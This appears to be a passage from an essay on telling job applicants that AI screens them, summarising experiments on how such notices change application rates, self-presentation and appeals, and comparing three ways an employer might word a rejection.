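An invitation that mentions AI puts some people off. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at an American university about short-term jobs that matched their profiles. Employers had chosen the keywords and software had searched for them, so the researchers could truthfully credit the same match to the employer or to an AI algorithm. Crediting the AI cut the share of students who clicked by 2.3 percentage points, while crediting the employer made no difference. The overall click rate was 8.2%. Because both descriptions were of the same process, the students were reacting partly to the label.

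A later version of the study, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, finds that participation fell by about a quarter and links this to what people expect of AI, including more competition for each job. The first version finds the drop mainly among students outside science and technology, while the second finds its patterns strongest among people with a technical background, so the overall drop is safer to rely on than either breakdown. *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2023), a field experiment with 2,000 potential candidates for a public organisation, also found significantly less interest when the organisation disclosed its use of AI.

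In these experiments the recruiter made the first approach, and an email is easy to ignore. People who have already applied seem harder to discourage. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, invited applicants for American technology jobs to record answers to interview questions. They told some that AI would assess the recordings and others that the hiring team would. Completion was three percentage points lower in the AI group, a gap that could be due to chance. The recording itself deterred far more people. Of those invited to make one, 40% completed it, compared with 68% for a live online interview and 85% for a control group that only had to confirm its interest.

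An average can also hide opposite reactions. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran a similar test with 726 applicants for a web developer job, who had to type answers to five questions. When the invitation named AI as the evaluator instead of an "in-person hiring team", completion rose from about 52% to 69% among women and fell from about 60% to 48% among men. In a separate survey, women in technology jobs expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI. If that explains the result, the notice helped people judge whether applying was worth the effort, as disclosure is supposed to do. However, fewer than 200 of the applicants were women, so the estimate for them is rough.

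Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found the reverse. In their online experiment, evaluation by a language model lowered application rates, more so for women than for men, even when a human was also involved. Their participants considered four kinds of evaluation one after another, while the web developers saw only one and were seeking a real job. Attitudes to AI may also have changed in the four years between the experiments. An employer can't safely predict from this evidence which applicants a notice will deter.

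### How applicants change their answers

People also emphasise their analytical side when they expect AI to assess them. Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them online, and found that people do this because they assume that AI values it. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for an event planning job and rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). The average was 4.41 when the advertisement named AI as the assessor and 4.02 when it named a human. The researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, but their controlled experiments had similar results.

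One of those experiments included people who described themselves with no assessor in mind. They averaged 5.42 on an analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing AI. Applicants adjust their descriptions for a human too, but they adjust them more for AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would be accepted under AI assessment but rejected under human assessment.

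This kind of adaptation helps Ruth only if her guess about the tool is right. If the tool scores empathy for a customer service job, playing up her logic would lower her score, and she would have been better off without the notice. But withholding the notice doesn't prevent the problem, since applicants guess anyway. Among the people who had played the assessment games, those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the link was weak.

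Better information can remove the distortion. In one experiment, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to consider that their assumptions about the algorithm might be wrong, and those participants no longer presented themselves differently to AI and human assessors. In another, participants who were asked to write down why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human. Telling people that AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Goergen and colleagues advise companies, in an article for managers, to be open about what their AI evaluates. An employer could name the qualities it assesses, such as patience with customers, without publishing the words the tool counts.

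### Objecting, and winning

None of these hiring experiments told rejected applicants about AI and then counted how many objected.

American health insurance offers a rough comparison, because refusal letters there have to explain how to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so most of the others might have lost if they had appealed, but it would be surprising if none of them had a good case. The figures don't separate refusals that involved AI, and they can't show whether knowing about AI makes people more likely to appeal.

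Winning a review also helps less in hiring than in insurance. An insurer that reverses a denial can pay for the treatment, but an employer that reviews Ruth's application after filling all 100 places has no job left to offer her. An offer of review helps only if it comes while some places are still open.

Job seekers do want these rights. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 people in the US to make eight choices, each between two invented hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

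| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

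People did not value an appeal more in systems that made more mistakes, although they should have if they wanted it mainly to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value such procedures partly for their own sake. These were choices on a screen, so they don't tell us how many people would actually appeal.

Someone who does appeal needs a reason to think the decision was wrong, and many explanations don't supply one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contesting as an attempt to change a decision already made. If an employer writes that two more years of experience would have got Ruth an interview, she knows what to do before her next application, but she has no argument against this decision. Researchers call help with getting a better result next time recourse, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that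 they have studied it far more than contestability. The paper also points out that decision-makers have little incentive to hand over evidence against themselves. If a recruiter had the final say, Ruth would also need to know how the recruiter interpreted the AI's score.

### One refusal, three notices

Suppose the tool gives Ruth 41 out of 100, the cut-off is 50, and the software rejects her. The employer could truthfully describe this in three ways.

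| Wording | What Ruth learns | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "We may use automated tools" | That the employer has not ruled out using software | Ask whether it used any on her application |
| "An AI score was one factor" | That AI was involved in her case | Ask for the score, and ask what the other factors were |
| "An AI score of 41 against a cut-off of 50 led to this refusal, and a person can review it" | That the score decided the outcome, and by how much she missed | Ask for the review, check the data behind the score, and compare notes with other applicants |

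The first sentence is weak evidence that the employer uses AI, because cautious lawyers add it either way. Suppose 60% of employers use AI, and the sentence appears in notices from 90% of those employers and 60% of the rest. Reading it would raise Ruth's estimate that this employer uses AI only from 60% to 69%.

The second shows that AI was involved, but "one factor" could mean a score that broke a tie or a score that the recruiter followed 98% of the time. Ruth could waste effort arguing about a score that hardly mattered, or give up because she assumes that the other factors decided the outcome.

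The third would make it hard for the employer to claim later that a recruiter had weighed the whole application. In the EU or the UK, Ruth could cite the email when asserting her rights over solely automated decisions. But it still doesn't explain why she got 41. If the tool read her three years as a site manager as three months, she has no way of knowing. Adding "mainly because our system found three months of site management experience" would let her spot the mistake, and would probably help her more than the score and the cut-off together.

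The offer of review also needs to be specific. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for clear rules on who can challenge a decision, an easy way to file a challenge, a plain-language notice of the right to do so, and an impartial review by a set date. For Ruth, that could mean being told to reply to the email within a week if she wants a review, and being promised that someone who hasn't seen her score will read her application before the last places are filled.

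The chatbot experiment is the closest test of these wordings, and its results favour specific information over a bare label. But people can resist a persuasive bot while they are talking to it, whereas Ruth's score is already fixed. A precise number might even discourage her, because "41 against 50" looks more like a measurement and less like an opinion than "one factor" does.

An employer rejecting 9,900 people could test this cheaply by sending each of the three wordings to 3,300 of them at random and counting the requests for review. If 1% of one group and 2% of another asked for a review, that would be 33 requests against 66, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The employer could then count how many reviews changed the outcome to see whether the extra requests helped the applicants.

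### The case against telling people

Disclosure can stop working if notices are everywhere. Someone who applies for 50 jobs and gets a notice before and after each application receives 100 notices, and will soon stop reading them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their detailed disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it. This is a good argument against putting a notice on every spell-checked letter, but a weaker one against adding a sentence to a rejection email, because the recipient has a reason to read it. Notices also have other readers. Cornell students searched for New York's notices, and their findings were useful to people who never looked.

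A second worry is that a notice moves responsibility from the employer to the applicant. Once Ruth has read that she may opt out or appeal, the company can treat her silence as consent. Using either right might also count against her. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which an applicant's choice between a human and an AI interviewer gives employers a clue to the applicant's ability. In the model, when employers use this clue, weaker applicants end up worse off than if employers had assigned interviewers at random. Employers could avoid this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

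The survey of job seekers adds to this worry. If the option to appeal attracts applicants equally whether the system makes few mistakes or many, an employer can win their approval with a review stage that almost never changes a decision. Requiring employers to publish how many decisions they review and how many they reverse would expose such reviews and keep the burden of proof on the employer.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it may scare people away from tools that would treat them better than a human would. The commercial AI tool in the recorded interviews rated women and under-represented minorities higher than professional recruiters did, and its scores predicted the applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well.

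In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice that identified itself as AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. Of those assigned to the AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. In a survey, 3.30% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of the human group. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. If they would otherwise have been as likely to get an offer as the rest of the AI group, and they got no second chance, about five in every 1,000 applicants lost an offer by ending the interview.

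That harm is real but small, and 78% of those given a choice in the same experiment picked the AI, which suggests that openness need not drive people away. The applicants who walked out also had no way to know that this tool would serve them well. Another employer's tool might not, and a company that hides its AI for the applicants' own good is asking them to trust its opinion of its own software. *The transparency dilemma* also found that deployers who stay silent risk losing more trust if somebody exposes them than if they disclose the AI themselves.

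The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment with nearly 250 people in which applicants did not believe employers who described their AI as unbiased. The claim may even have caused resentment. An employer whose tool does treat people better could instead offer evidence by publishing its selection rates and reversed decisions, which applicants could compare with those of employers who rely on people.
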